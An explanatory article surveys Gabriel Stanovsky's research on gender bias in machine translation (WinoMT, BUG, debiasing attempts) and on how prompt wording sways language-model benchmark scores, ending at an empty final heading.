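# Gabriel Stanovsky on gender bias in machine translation and reliable evaluation of language models

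## Stanovsky and the 2019 test of gender in machine translation

Gabriel Stanovsky is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. In 2019 he led the first large test of whether machine translation gets people's gender right. Much of his later work is about the broader question of how much one can learn about a language system from its test score.

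He studied under Michael Elhadad at Ben-Gurion University and earned his doctorate with Ido Dagan at Bar-Ilan University. Technion's *Gabriel Stanovsky* (2020), a notice for a lecture he gave that January, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in Seattle, working with Luke Zettlemoyer and Noah Smith at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. He now heads SLAB, a group at the Hebrew University, which according to HUJI AI Hub's *Language and Cognition* page builds language models for questions in archaeology, law, medicine and other fields. In June 2025 he won the Krill Prize, an Israeli award for early-career scientists, as Steigman (2025) reported in *Hebrew University Researchers Awarded Prestigious 2025 Krill Prize for Scientific Excellence*.

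### Gender, pronouns and shortcuts

English nouns for people seldom show gender. "Doctor" can mean a man or a woman, and the reader needs a pronoun such as "he" or "she" to know which. Spanish has grammatical gender, which marks nouns and the words that agree with them as masculine or feminine, so a male doctor is *el doctor* and a female doctor is *la doctora*. Anyone translating "doctor" into Spanish has to choose between these forms, even though the English noun doesn't indicate which is correct.

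A pronoun often shows whether the person in a sentence is a man or a woman. To use it, a translator must work out whom it refers to, a task that researchers call coreference resolution. A program that has learned from examples may skip this step and guess from the job title. If most doctors in the training text are men, making every doctor masculine will be right most of the time on similar text, but wrong when the doctor is a woman. This pattern is a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what makes the answer right. Stanovsky used the example of doctors and nurses in the Technion lecture, where he argued that leading models do well by "finding spurious patterns in the data".

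Average scores can hide this error. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and the usual translation benchmarks measure overall quality. If few of their sentences mention female doctors, a system can translate all of those women as men and its score will barely drop. Detecting the error requires a challenge set, a test set built to probe one specific ability or failing.

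The systems Stanovsky tested in 2019 only translated text. Much translation now comes from large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text and often train further for particular uses. Users direct these models with a prompt, the text given to the model as input. For example, in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues prompted their models with "Translate the following text from English into Italian", followed by the sentence to be translated.

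### One sentence through the test

In December 2018 Google Translate began to offer both a masculine and a feminine translation when a user typed a single English word, as Slator reported. It did not do this for whole sentences. Earlier researchers had noticed, but only in small studies, that online services translated nurses as female and programmers as male regardless of context. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, set out to measure this bias across many languages. Their paper was a candidate for the best-paper award at ACL, a leading conference in the field, according to Stanovsky's list of *Publications*.

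Their running example is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure." The nurse is helping, so "her" must refer to the doctor, who is therefore a woman. The English doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues gave a correct Spanish translation in their conference slides: "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento."

The method first runs the English sentence through the translation system. In the paper's example, the Spanish translation begins "El doctor". Next, a program named fast_align pairs the English and Spanish words, matching "the doctor" with "el doctor". A grammar tool for the target language then identifies the gender from the Spanish words, here masculine because of *el* and the bare ending of *doctor*. The last step compares this result with the label on the English sentence, which is female, and counts an error. The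 Spanish *le* in "le ayudara" can refer to a man or a woman, so a Spanish reader could not tell from the translation that the doctor was a woman.

The method uses no human translators, so it is easy to extend. Adding a language requires only a tool that identifies gender from its word forms. In Arabic, for example, a single letter, the *ta marbuta*, marks the feminine.

### Where the sentences come from

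Stanovsky and colleagues created WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences, by combining two existing sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Two independent groups had made these sets to test coreference resolution in English, and both gave their papers the same main title.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced Winogender in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger. "She" is the paramedic in the template that ends "even though she knew it was too late", but must be the passenger in the one where "she" was already dead. Each template comes with "he", "she" and "they", and with either a specific second person or "someone", which makes 720 sentences. Ten online workers judged every sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended ones.

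Computer programs did worse. Women were 38.5% of American managers at the time, but only about 5% of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news were female. The three coreference systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested identified no managers as female.

WinoBias comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two occupations from a list of 40. Some sentences require knowledge of the world to tell whom the pronoun refers to, as when a physician hires a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients. In others the grammar is enough. WinoBias uses US labour statistics to classify roles as stereotypical. A female nurse is stereotypical because 90% of American nurses in those figures were women, and a female carpenter is not, because 2% of carpenters were. WinoBias splits the list in the middle, so accountant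 (61% women) counts as a stereotypically female role just as nurse does.

Stanovsky and colleagues count 1,826 male, 1,822 female and 240 neutral sentences (with "they") in the combined set. The male and female totals appear to be swapped, since the columns of their table add up to 1,822 male and 1,826 female sentences, but the difference is too small to affect what follows. Manna and colleagues count 1,584 stereotypical and 1,584 non-stereotypical sentences, which together make up the 3,168 sentences of the WinoBias part.

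### Three scores

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated person has the right gender. A single percentage cannot show who bears the errors, so Stanovsky and colleagues added two gaps, which they describe in terms of a standard measure, F1. It scores one category at a time. For the feminine, precision is the share of real women among the people whom the system made feminine, and recall is the share of all the women in the set whom the system made feminine. F1 combines them:

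F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system gets a high F1 only if precision and recall are both high. The gaps are then

ΔG = F1 on masculine roles − F1 on feminine roles

ΔS = F1 on stereotypical roles − F1 on non-stereotypical roles

In practice, one can safely read ΔS as a difference in accuracy. Google's Spanish accuracy was 67% on stereotypical roles and 46% on the others, a difference of 21 points, and the published ΔS is 21.3. The two figures are just as close for the other seven languages. Saunders and Byrne (2020) explicitly define ΔS as an accuracy difference in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*.

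### The results of 2019

The test covered four commercial systems (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SYSTRAN) and two academic models. For each language, the table shows the lowest and highest scores among the commercial systems. Amazon had no system for Ukrainian.

| Into | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 45.6 to 59.4 | 15.4 to 46.3 | 15.0 to 23.2 |
| French | 44.7 to 63.6 | 6.4 to 44.0 | 9.4 to 29.7 |
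| Italian | 38.9 to 42.4 | 27.8 to 47.5 | 9.4 to 21.5 |
| Russian | 36.8 to 39.7 | 34.7 to 44.1 | 8.5 to 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 28.9 to 41.3 | 22.4 to 46.9 | 10.8 to 12.9 |
| Hebrew | 46.6 to 53.7 | 7.9 to 20.5 | 24.5 to 47.3 |
| Arabic | 47.0 to 49.8 | 38.5 to 49.4 | 5.3 to 19.0 |
| German | 48.6 to 74.1 | 0.0 to 34.5 | 10.3 to 30.2 |

The academic models each translated into one language. The French model had an accuracy of 49.4%, a ΔG of 2.6 and a ΔS of 16.1. The German model's figures were 52.5%, 7.3 and 8.4.

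Accuracy ranged from 28.9% (SYSTRAN, Ukrainian) to 74.1% (Microsoft, German), and Stanovsky and colleagues remarked that even the best system for a language often did little better than a random guess. That comparison is a bit harsh, because the method counts an error whenever the grammar tool cannot find a gender, while a random guess always gives one. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, found that this happened to about 13% of the Russian items in a later round of tests, so the low Russian scores are partly due to the method.

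The unrecognised words explain much less of ΔS, which is positive for all six systems in every language they translated into, meaning that each system did better when a sentence fitted the stereotype.

A low ΔS, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles, doesn't show that a system treats men and women equally. SYSTRAN's French has a ΔS of 9.4, far below the 26.7 of Google's French, but its accuracy is 45.0 and its ΔG, the gap between masculine and feminine F1, is 44.0. A system that made everybody masculine could have a ΔS of zero. In a test with 100 men and 100 women, half of each in stereotypical roles, it would get all the men right and all the women wrong. Masculine precision would be 50% and recall 100%, giving a masculine F1 of about 67. Feminine F1 would be zero, so ΔG would also be about 67. But the stereotypical and non-stereotypical halves would each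 contain 50 men and 50 women, so accuracy would be 50% in both and ΔS would be exactly zero.

SYSTRAN's French is partway to that extreme, as its large ΔG shows. Google got 80% of the stereotypical French roles right and 54% of the others, so its accuracy on the non-stereotypical roles was still higher than SYSTRAN's overall 45.0%. Saunders and Byrne pointed out more generally that low accuracy can distort ΔS, and they added a simpler check, the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to 1 on a balanced set.

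ΔG can mislead in the same way, so accuracy, ΔG and ΔS need to be read together. Microsoft's German translation has the highest accuracy in the table and a ΔG of 0.0, which means it translated men and women equally well overall. But its ΔS is 30.2, which means it did far better with people whose jobs fitted the stereotype.

### Pretty doctors

Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before every female person in the English sentences and "handsome" before every male one, to see whether one stereotype would cancel another. It often did, with Google's accuracy rising from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. The mean gain was 8.6 points, according to the conference slides.

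In one of their examples, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate rendered the baker in Spanish as the masculine *el panadero* but kept the feminine *ella* for "she", which then matched no one in the sentence. When the English had "pretty baker", it produced *la panadera bonita*. The system could therefore produce the feminine noun, but the pronoun had not been enough to make it do so. The translation researcher Libovický (2019), in *Machine Translation Weekly 11*, tried the doctor sentence on Google Translate that September. He got the masculine *Der Arzt* in German and *Le médecin* in French, and found that a "pretty" doctor got the right gender.

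Stanovsky and colleagues call this impractical as a remedy. Adding "pretty" to the right person requires already knowing whom the pronoun refers to, which is the problem the translation system failed to solve. The Spanish translation also calls the baker pretty, which the original text did not. The result is useful as evidence, because adding an irrelevant adjective changed the output when the relevant pronoun had not.

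### How far to trust the automatic reading

All of these figures depend on software that pairs words and reads endings, which sometimes makes mistakes. To find out how often, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and language and had two native speakers mark the person's gender in each, for a total of 9,600 judgments. The software agreed with the annotators 87% of the time on average, and above 85% for every language and system. The annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, falling short of full agreement because some translations were too garbled to judge. The software therefore did nearly as well as a person could with the same material.

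Most of its errors come from features of the languages. Hebrew normally omits vowel marks, so the words for a male and a female baker look identical. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, so it no longer shows gender. Some nouns, such as Spanish *sastre* (tailor) and French *soldat* (soldier), have no feminine form.

Random misreadings should matter little, because they affect both halves of the set alike and, if anything, make ΔS smaller. Nouns with a single form for both genders are a bigger problem. Where a language lacks a feminine word for a typically male trade, the method may count a woman in that trade as an error whatever the system does, and those errors all fall in the non-stereotypical half. Kocmi and colleagues later listed sixteen professions without a feminine form in Polish, including driver, mechanic and sheriff. Some of ΔS may therefore reflect gaps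 in a language's vocabulary rather than bias in the translation system. In Spanish, at least, the jump in accuracy after adding "pretty" suggests that many of the feminine words existed.

### What invented sentences can establish

WinoMT contains as many women as men, and in its sentences with "he" or "she", the context shows the person's gender. If a system still gets the gender right more often for male doctors than for female ones, the job title must be influencing a choice that should depend only on the pronoun. Ordinary text rarely supports such a clear inference, because the stereotype usually matches the person's actual gender.

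A high score on the test does not show that a system is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues wrote that Winogender can demonstrate bias in a system "but not prove its absence", and Zhao and colleagues gave the same warning about WinoBias. A system could pass on these 3,888 sentences and fail on others, especially since a public set of this size is, as Stanovsky and colleagues admit, easy to overfit. A single correct translation also proves little, since a system may choose "la enfermera" for a female nurse because of the pronoun or because of the stereotype. Manna and colleagues therefore give credit only when a system gets both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence right. Under that rule, the score of the language model Llama 2 drops from 48.9% to 13.1%.

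There is also some doubt about what the sentences measure. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four fairness benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender, and found that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they are meant to measure. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original Winogender analysis for covering only "he" and "she" and for treating "she" and "her" as interchangeable, although coreference systems resolve some forms less accurately than others. The stereotypes are also American, so a ΔS for Russian or Arabic depends on who held which job in the United States.

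People still use the test despite this, and *HALF* (2025) applies the 2019 set-up to language models such as Claude 4 and GPT-4.1. However, the scores are not error rates for everyday translation. Researchers wrote each sentence to include two people and a pronoun that refers to one of them, and they made half of the gendered sentences go against the stereotype. SYSTRAN's 28.9% in Ukrainian therefore doesn't show how often its customers saw a person given the wrong gender in 2019. Measuring that requires sentences that people wrote for other purposes, which Stanovsky later collected with Shahar Levy and Koren Lazar in a corpus named BUG.

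## Gender bias in ordinary text and attempts to remove it

Stanovsky and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to WinoMT, which is that its sentences are artificial. A system may fall back on the job title to choose a gender because the sentences are odd, and do better on ordinary prose. Since the set is also easy to overfit, Stanovsky and colleagues suggested adding natural sentences and building a larger corpus that could also be used for training.

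### Real sentences

In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) built such a corpus, called BUG. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns, each linking a profession to a pronoun that should refer to it. One pattern matches a noun followed by a relative clause whose object is "himself" or "herself", as in "an officer who distinguished himself". They ran the patterns through SPIKE, a search engine that finds text by its grammar, on Wikipedia, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and research papers on Covid-19. They kept only sentences that mention one of 183 professions, which removed nouns like "princess" that already specify a gender.

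BUG has 108,419 sentences, about 28 times as many as WinoMT, and nearly three quarters of them come from Wikipedia. Its sentences average 31 words, compared with 14 in WinoMT. In BUG, 35% of sentences contain more than one pronoun.

Grammar alone doesn't always show whom a pronoun refers to. Seventeen annotators checked 1,700 of the sentences and found that BUG had labeled the person's gender correctly in 85%. One of the errors is a sentence about a physician "who respects her autonomy", where "her" refers to a patient named Ann but the pattern labels the physician as a woman. In another, a captain orders "her crew" to abandon ship, and "her" may refer to the ship.

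Levy and colleagues tested three freely available translation models (Opus-MT, mBART50 and M2M-100) in eight languages. ΔG, the gap between masculine and feminine F1, and ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles, were positive in all 24 combinations of model and language. ΔS ranged from 12.4 for Opus-MT in Arabic to 24.3 for the same model in Hebrew, and these values are within the range of the 2019 results. ΔS was larger in sentences with more pronouns.

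Accuracy on BUG averaged 69.9%, far above the 2019 scores, but the comparison needs care because BUG has three men for every woman. A system that translated everyone as masculine would score 76% on BUG and 47% on WinoMT. The imbalance also affects ΔG. Suppose a set has 75 men and 25 women, and a system gets 80% of each right. Its masculine F1 is 86 and its feminine F1 is 67, because the 15 men it made feminine lower its feminine precision. Its ΔG is therefore 19, even though it is equally accurate for men and women.

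The wrong labels probably inflate ΔS as well. When the pronoun belongs to someone else, the sentence is more likely to look non-stereotypical, like the one about Ann's physician, and a system that makes the physician masculine is wrongly marked as making an error. BUG is good evidence that the bias also appears in text not written as a test, but WinoMT is a cleaner measure of its size. Levy and colleagues also released a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences and a hand-checked one of 1,720, but their translation scores are for the whole corpus.

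BUG is large enough for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned SpanBERT, a coreference model, on the roughly 29,900 non-stereotypical sentences, such as those with female mechanics or male nurses, and tested it on the hand-checked ones. ΔS fell from 6.0 to 2.9 and ΔG from 10.2 to 5.8, but overall accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to also fell slightly, from 65.1% to 64.1%. The training may have weakened the stereotype without improving the model's use of context. Levy and colleagues didn't try the same with a translation model.

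### Do better translators have less bias?

Kocmi and colleagues ran WinoMT on 23 systems from the 2020 contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Four of the systems were anonymised online services, and not every system covered every language. Czech and Polish were new to the test, and the researchers added lists of word forms for both. The software then agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time in Czech and 98.8% in Polish, compared with an average of 87% in 2019.

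| Into | Systems | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 12 | 49.9 to 83.6 | 2.2 to 38.3 | 16.3 to 34.5 |
| German | 13 | 49.5 to 75.9 | −1.9 to 34.5 | 5.9 to 24.5 |
| Polish | 14 | 46.1 to 71.2 | 11.8 to 50.3 | 4.3 to 35.1 |
| Russian | 8 | 34.1 to 47.7 | 16.2 to 37.8 | 6.7 to 17.5 |

Every system had a positive ΔS in every language. A system from Charles University had the best score, 83.6% in Czech. Its developers had trained it on whole documents instead of single sentences, which may have helped it with pronouns. In Polish, some trades have no common feminine noun, and the systems gave women in those trades the correct gender only 1.5% of the time.

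Kocmi and colleagues compared these scores with general translation quality, measured by BLEU, an automatic score of how closely a translation matches a human one. Systems with higher BLEU had higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.66) and a smaller ΔG, but a slightly larger ΔS. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems make fewer errors but rely more on stereotypes.

The Polish results are a reason to be cautious about that last correlation. Like SYSTRAN's French in 2019, the zlabs-nlp system's Polish had a low ΔS (4.3) but poor accuracy (46.1%) and a very large ΔG (50.3), because it tended to make everyone masculine. When such a system improves, it will probably translate female nurses correctly before female mechanics, so ΔS rises even though fewer people are given the wrong gender. The best Czech system had a ΔS of 22.7, lower than that of eight of its eleven rivals. Better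 systems tended to make fewer gender errors, but none was free of the stereotype.

### Balancing the data

Kocmi and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to training data with more stereotypical examples than non-stereotypical ones. An obvious remedy is to balance the data, either by adding non-stereotypical examples or by removing those that a model can solve too easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argued that balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation, and that enough of it would also remove the information the model is supposed to learn.

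They start from a strict standard that Gardner and colleagues had proposed in 2021, under which no single word may predict the answer. For every word w and every label y from a set of labels Y,

p(y | w) = 1 / |Y|

In a two-label dataset that meets the standard, each word appears equally often with both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a tiny training set for judging whether a text is positive or negative: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and can only guess at "good" alone.

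The next step would be to balance pairs of words too, by adding "very good" with a negative label and the other three pairs with their opposite labels. A model could then learn nothing from the data. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. There may be a level in between that removes the harmful correlations and keeps the useful ones, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether it exists and whether anyone could find it.

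They also doubt that one should want to find it. Readers constantly fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model without them would understand less. They make an exception for social bias, where they accept that one may want to stop a model from learning the correlation, although balancing remains a limited way to do it.

The argument is strongest against the hope of a perfectly clean dataset. It doesn't show that balancing is useless, and Schwartz and Stanovsky say outright that it can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise. They would put more effort into three alternatives:

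- Training data with richer contexts, including negation, sarcasm and metaphor.
- Models that can decline to answer or ask the user. One model they tried rated "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the writer may well have been disappointed.
- Learning a task from a few examples or none, which exposes the model to fewer quirks of a large task-specific dataset. It may still have picked up correlations in its original training.

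Google Translate offers both a masculine and a feminine translation for a single word, which is close to the second idea because it leaves the choice to the user.

Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, studied how word frequency interacts with the way a model splits text into pieces, called tokens. Rare words tend to split into several tokens, and feminine job titles are rare. The German sample had almost ten masculine forms for each feminine one. Feminine forms split into more tokens, but once the researchers accounted for frequency, they found no significant link between splitting and errors. They then fine-tuned Opus-MT on equal numbers of "He is the..." and "She is the..." sentences and added the job titles to its vocabulary as whole words. In German, the ΔG gap narrowed from 9.6 to 1.1, but the ΔS gap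 widened from 12.5 to 21.7.

### Editing the model's word representations

Another approach leaves the training data alone and edits the finished model. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and several methods try to erase gender from these lists. Their developers had mostly tested them on the embeddings themselves, so Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, asked whether they improve actual translations. (The first author is the Eluz of the 2023 study, under another spelling.)

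The researchers applied three debiasing methods to Opus-MT. Hard-Debiasing removes a gender component computed from chosen word pairs, INLP learns the gender direction from data, and LEACE changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover gender from them. Opus-MT has an encoder, which processes the English, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The researchers edited the embeddings at the encoder's input, the decoder's input or the decoder's output. Hard-Debiasing helped only at the encoder. INLP and LEACE helped at the decoder, but at the encoder they lowered average accuracy from 48.1% to about 43%.

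The methods work on whole words, which is awkward in a model that splits them. Editing every token garbled the translations. Editing only job titles that form a single token worked best, with these results on WinoMT's 1,584 non-stereotypical sentences:

| Into | Job titles that are one token | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| Hebrew | 65% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
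| Russian | 59% | 41.0% | 41.2% |

The gains rise with the share of single-token titles, as one would expect if splitting them is the obstacle, though three languages are limited evidence. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the best results in this table average 50.5%, while the paper elsewhere reports an average of 53.8% for LEACE over the same languages. Both figures cannot be right if they describe the same test. In a manual check, Hard-Debiasing changed 184 of the 1,584 translations and corrected the gender in 32% of those, or about 59 sentences.

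None of these repairs comes close to solving the problem. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies, likewise concludes that the problem has no simple technical solution.

### Language models as translators

The most direct comparison with 2019 is for Italian. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2 and two versions that other developers had adapted for translation. TowerBase was trained further on translation data, and TowerInstruct was also trained on examples of instructions and answers. Manna and colleagues compared these three with three older translation models, whose scores come from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). The last column applies their stricter rule, which requires both the "he" and the "she" version to be right.

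| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stereotypical (%) | Non-stereotypical (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 42.6 | 55.7 | 34.2 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 75.9 | 49.7 | 36.7 |

Accuracy has risen since 2019, when the commercial systems scored between 38.9% and 42.4% in Italian. The stereotype gap hasn't shrunk, since in every row it is at least 21.5 points, the largest Italian ΔS in 2019. The language models also didn't beat the older translation models. Training on instructions helped most, raising accuracy on women from 23.3% in Llama 2 to 52.0% in TowerInstruct, although accuracy on men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%.

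These models are small, with seven billion parameters each, and other models can do much better. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) used a spoken version of WinoMT and found that ΔG and ΔS were near zero for systems that transcribe the speech and then translate the transcript with Tower+, a later Tower model. Many of the other systems still did better on stereotypical roles. Across all the systems, those that treated men and women more equally also tended to rely less on stereotypes.

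Bias also persists where the source text states the gender plainly. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tests translation from German, where nouns such as *Ärztin* (female doctor) mark gender, so a system doesn't have to infer it from a pronoun. The study found bias in most of the systems it tested, a group that included GPT-4o-mini.

The 2019 finding therefore still holds for many systems, but no longer for all. All these results predate the leading models of late 2026.

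### Two genders and no doubt

Manna and colleagues call WinoMT's restriction to masculine and feminine a major limitation. The set includes some sentences with "they", but Kocmi and colleagues had to drop them in Czech and Polish, which have no neutral job titles. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that gender identity isn't binary but say they study grammatical gender, which has fixed forms in these languages. That fairly describes what the test measures, but it leaves out the newer forms that some writers use. Eluz and colleagues admit they neglect these forms and expect models to handle them even worse than feminine ones. In their German sample, they counted 7 uses of the inclusive ending "\*in", as in *Mechaniker\*in*, and 1,351 feminine forms.

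WinoMT's failure to score ambiguous cases is a more practical gap. In a sentence where the doctor asks the nurse to help her, WinoMT scores only the doctor's gender, so a system isn't penalized for making the nurse feminine by default. Eluz and colleagues defend the choice of unambiguous cases, arguing that accuracy needs a known right answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliunaite, Cheng and Vlachos propose measuring a model's uncertainty instead. They say it should be low when the context settles the gender and high when it doesn't.

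Other researchers count which gender a model uses when the text doesn't indicate one. Manna and colleagues replaced WinoMT's pronouns with "they" and found that, in translations where software could detect a gender, Llama 2 used the masculine 85% of the time and TowerInstruct 75%. *ConGA* (2026) found that two translation systems based on language models also used the masculine more often. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) adapted WinoMT to Basque, which has no grammatical gender, so that masculine and feminine translations are both plausible.

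Such counts need a separate standard because no single translation is wrong. The Basque study compares them with official employment statistics. A model that makes most mechanics masculine does well by that standard, but would look heavily biased if compared with an even split.

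## How much language-model scores depend on prompt wording

Most benchmark scores come from a single prompt, like the translation instruction that Manna and colleagues used with WinoMT. If a rewording such as "Put this text into Italian" would have produced a different score, the published score partly reflects the choice of words. A prompt variation is a change in a prompt's wording or format that keeps its meaning, and a model's prompt sensitivity is how much its score changes as a result. Since 2024, Stanovsky's group has argued that this sensitivity is large enough to make single-prompt comparisons unreliable.

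### Thousands of paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested language models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten came from LMENTRY, which has simple word tasks such as writing a word without a given letter. Fifteen came from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite, two mixed collections of reasoning and knowledge questions.

For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new instructions in three ways: rephrasing the original instruction, describing the task and then writing instructions from the description, and doing the latter in three separate calls with worked examples added. A member of the group read all 5,044 resulting paraphrases and kept 4,395, including 90% of those for LMENTRY and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers used 7 to 12 instructions per task that others had written by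 hand after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them.

Stanovsky and his colleagues ran 16 open models on LMENTRY and the 11 largest of these on BIG-bench Hard, with 100 examples per instruction. That makes about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and example. A smaller test added four OpenAI models. All 20 models date from 2023 or earlier.

Changing one word or punctuation mark in a prompt sometimes shifted a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. With the instruction "Write a word that omits the letter", UltraLM-13B was right 62% of the time and Flan-T5-XL 54%. When "lacks" replaced "omits", UltraLM-13B fell to 19% and Flan-T5-XL rose to 81%. On a rhyming task, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 8% to 85% when a colon replaced a comma.

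These are extreme cases, so Mizrahi and colleagues also measured how well all the instructions for a task agree on the ranking of the models. They used Kendall's W, a standard statistic that treats each instruction as a judge:

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of instructions, n the number of models, Rᵢ the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, and from 0.32 to 0.91 on the hand-written instructions for BIG-bench Lite. The ranking of models therefore depended heavily on the wording of the instruction for the word games, and less so for many of the reasoning tasks.

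Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases had a pair of instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. This is weaker evidence than W, because they picked the worst of thousands of possible pairs for each task.

### Best, average and combined scores

If the score depends on the instruction, an evaluator needs some way to summarise many scores. Mizrahi and colleagues propose several and argue that the choice should depend on what the evaluation is for. Let s(i) be a model's score, between 0 and 1, with instruction i from a set I of paraphrases. Then

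MaxP = the highest s(i) in I

AvgP = (1/|I|) × Σ s(i)

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP

MaxP is the maximum performance and AvgP the average. Sat, the saturation, is high when the average is close to the best. CPS is the combined performance score. Two invented models show how the ranking can change:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| AvgP | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sat | 0.80 | 0.98 |
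| CPS | 0.64 | 0.71 |

A company that builds one product around a fixed instruction can search for the best wording, and should choose A. A developer who wants to report how a new model performs across different phrasings should use the average, on which B scores higher. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the combined score for products such as a general chatbot, whose users write their own prompts, and B scores higher on that too. The case for the combined score is the least clear of the three, since people who type whatever comes to mind will get roughly the average performance and have little use for the maximum.

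On the rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but their averages across instruction wordings were 0.17 and 0.15. The highest of some 200 noisy scores is also partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues tell developers to retest the winning instruction on new examples.

The method can run without people checking the paraphrases. Leaving the faulty ones in hardly changed the rankings, except on one task whose official scoring script seems to contain an error.

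### Varying several features together

Paraphrasing changes only the instruction. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of multiple-choice prompts at once: 13 phrasings, 6 ways of labelling the options (such as letters or Roman numerals), 7 separators between them, 6 orders of the options, and zero or five sample questions with answers. These combine into 6,552 versions of each question. The researchers tested five small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets. The resulting public collection of more than 250 million model outputs took about 5,000 hours of GPU time to produce.

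Every feature of the prompt affected scores, even when the results were averaged over the other features. Phrasing alone moved the accuracy of Mistral-7B by 8 points. The model OLMo scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depending on the prompt. That range probably comes mainly from the order of the answer options rather than the wording. Some orders put the correct option in the same place every time, so a model that always picks the first option would score close to 100% if the correct one came first, and close to zero if it came anywhere else. Favoring one position is a real defect in a model, but a different one from misunderstanding a paraphrase.

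Habba and colleagues found that adding worked examples consistently narrowed the spread of scores, though the spread often stayed above 20 points and barely shrank on some datasets. *POSIX* (2024) had found that a single example gives most of this benefit and that a second or third adds little. Habba and colleagues also found that when a developer can test only some of the prompts, choosing the best value of each feature separately works better than copying the best complete prompt seen so far.

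Sometimes a model got a question wrong under every prompt variation. Habba and colleagues suggest treating such questions as inherently hard for that model. This is a better definition than a single failure, which could be due to the particular prompt. However, a model could also fail every variation because the answer key is wrong, so someone has to read these questions before drawing conclusions from them.

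*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool to help others run such tests. It splits a prompt into its instruction, format, worked examples and question, and varies each part separately. In a demonstration on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored between 20% and 50% depending on the prompt. Much of that range could be chance, because the test used only 50 questions. A model with an independent 35% chance of answering each question correctly on each prompt would show a range of about 27 points over 25 prompts.

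### How many prompts are enough?

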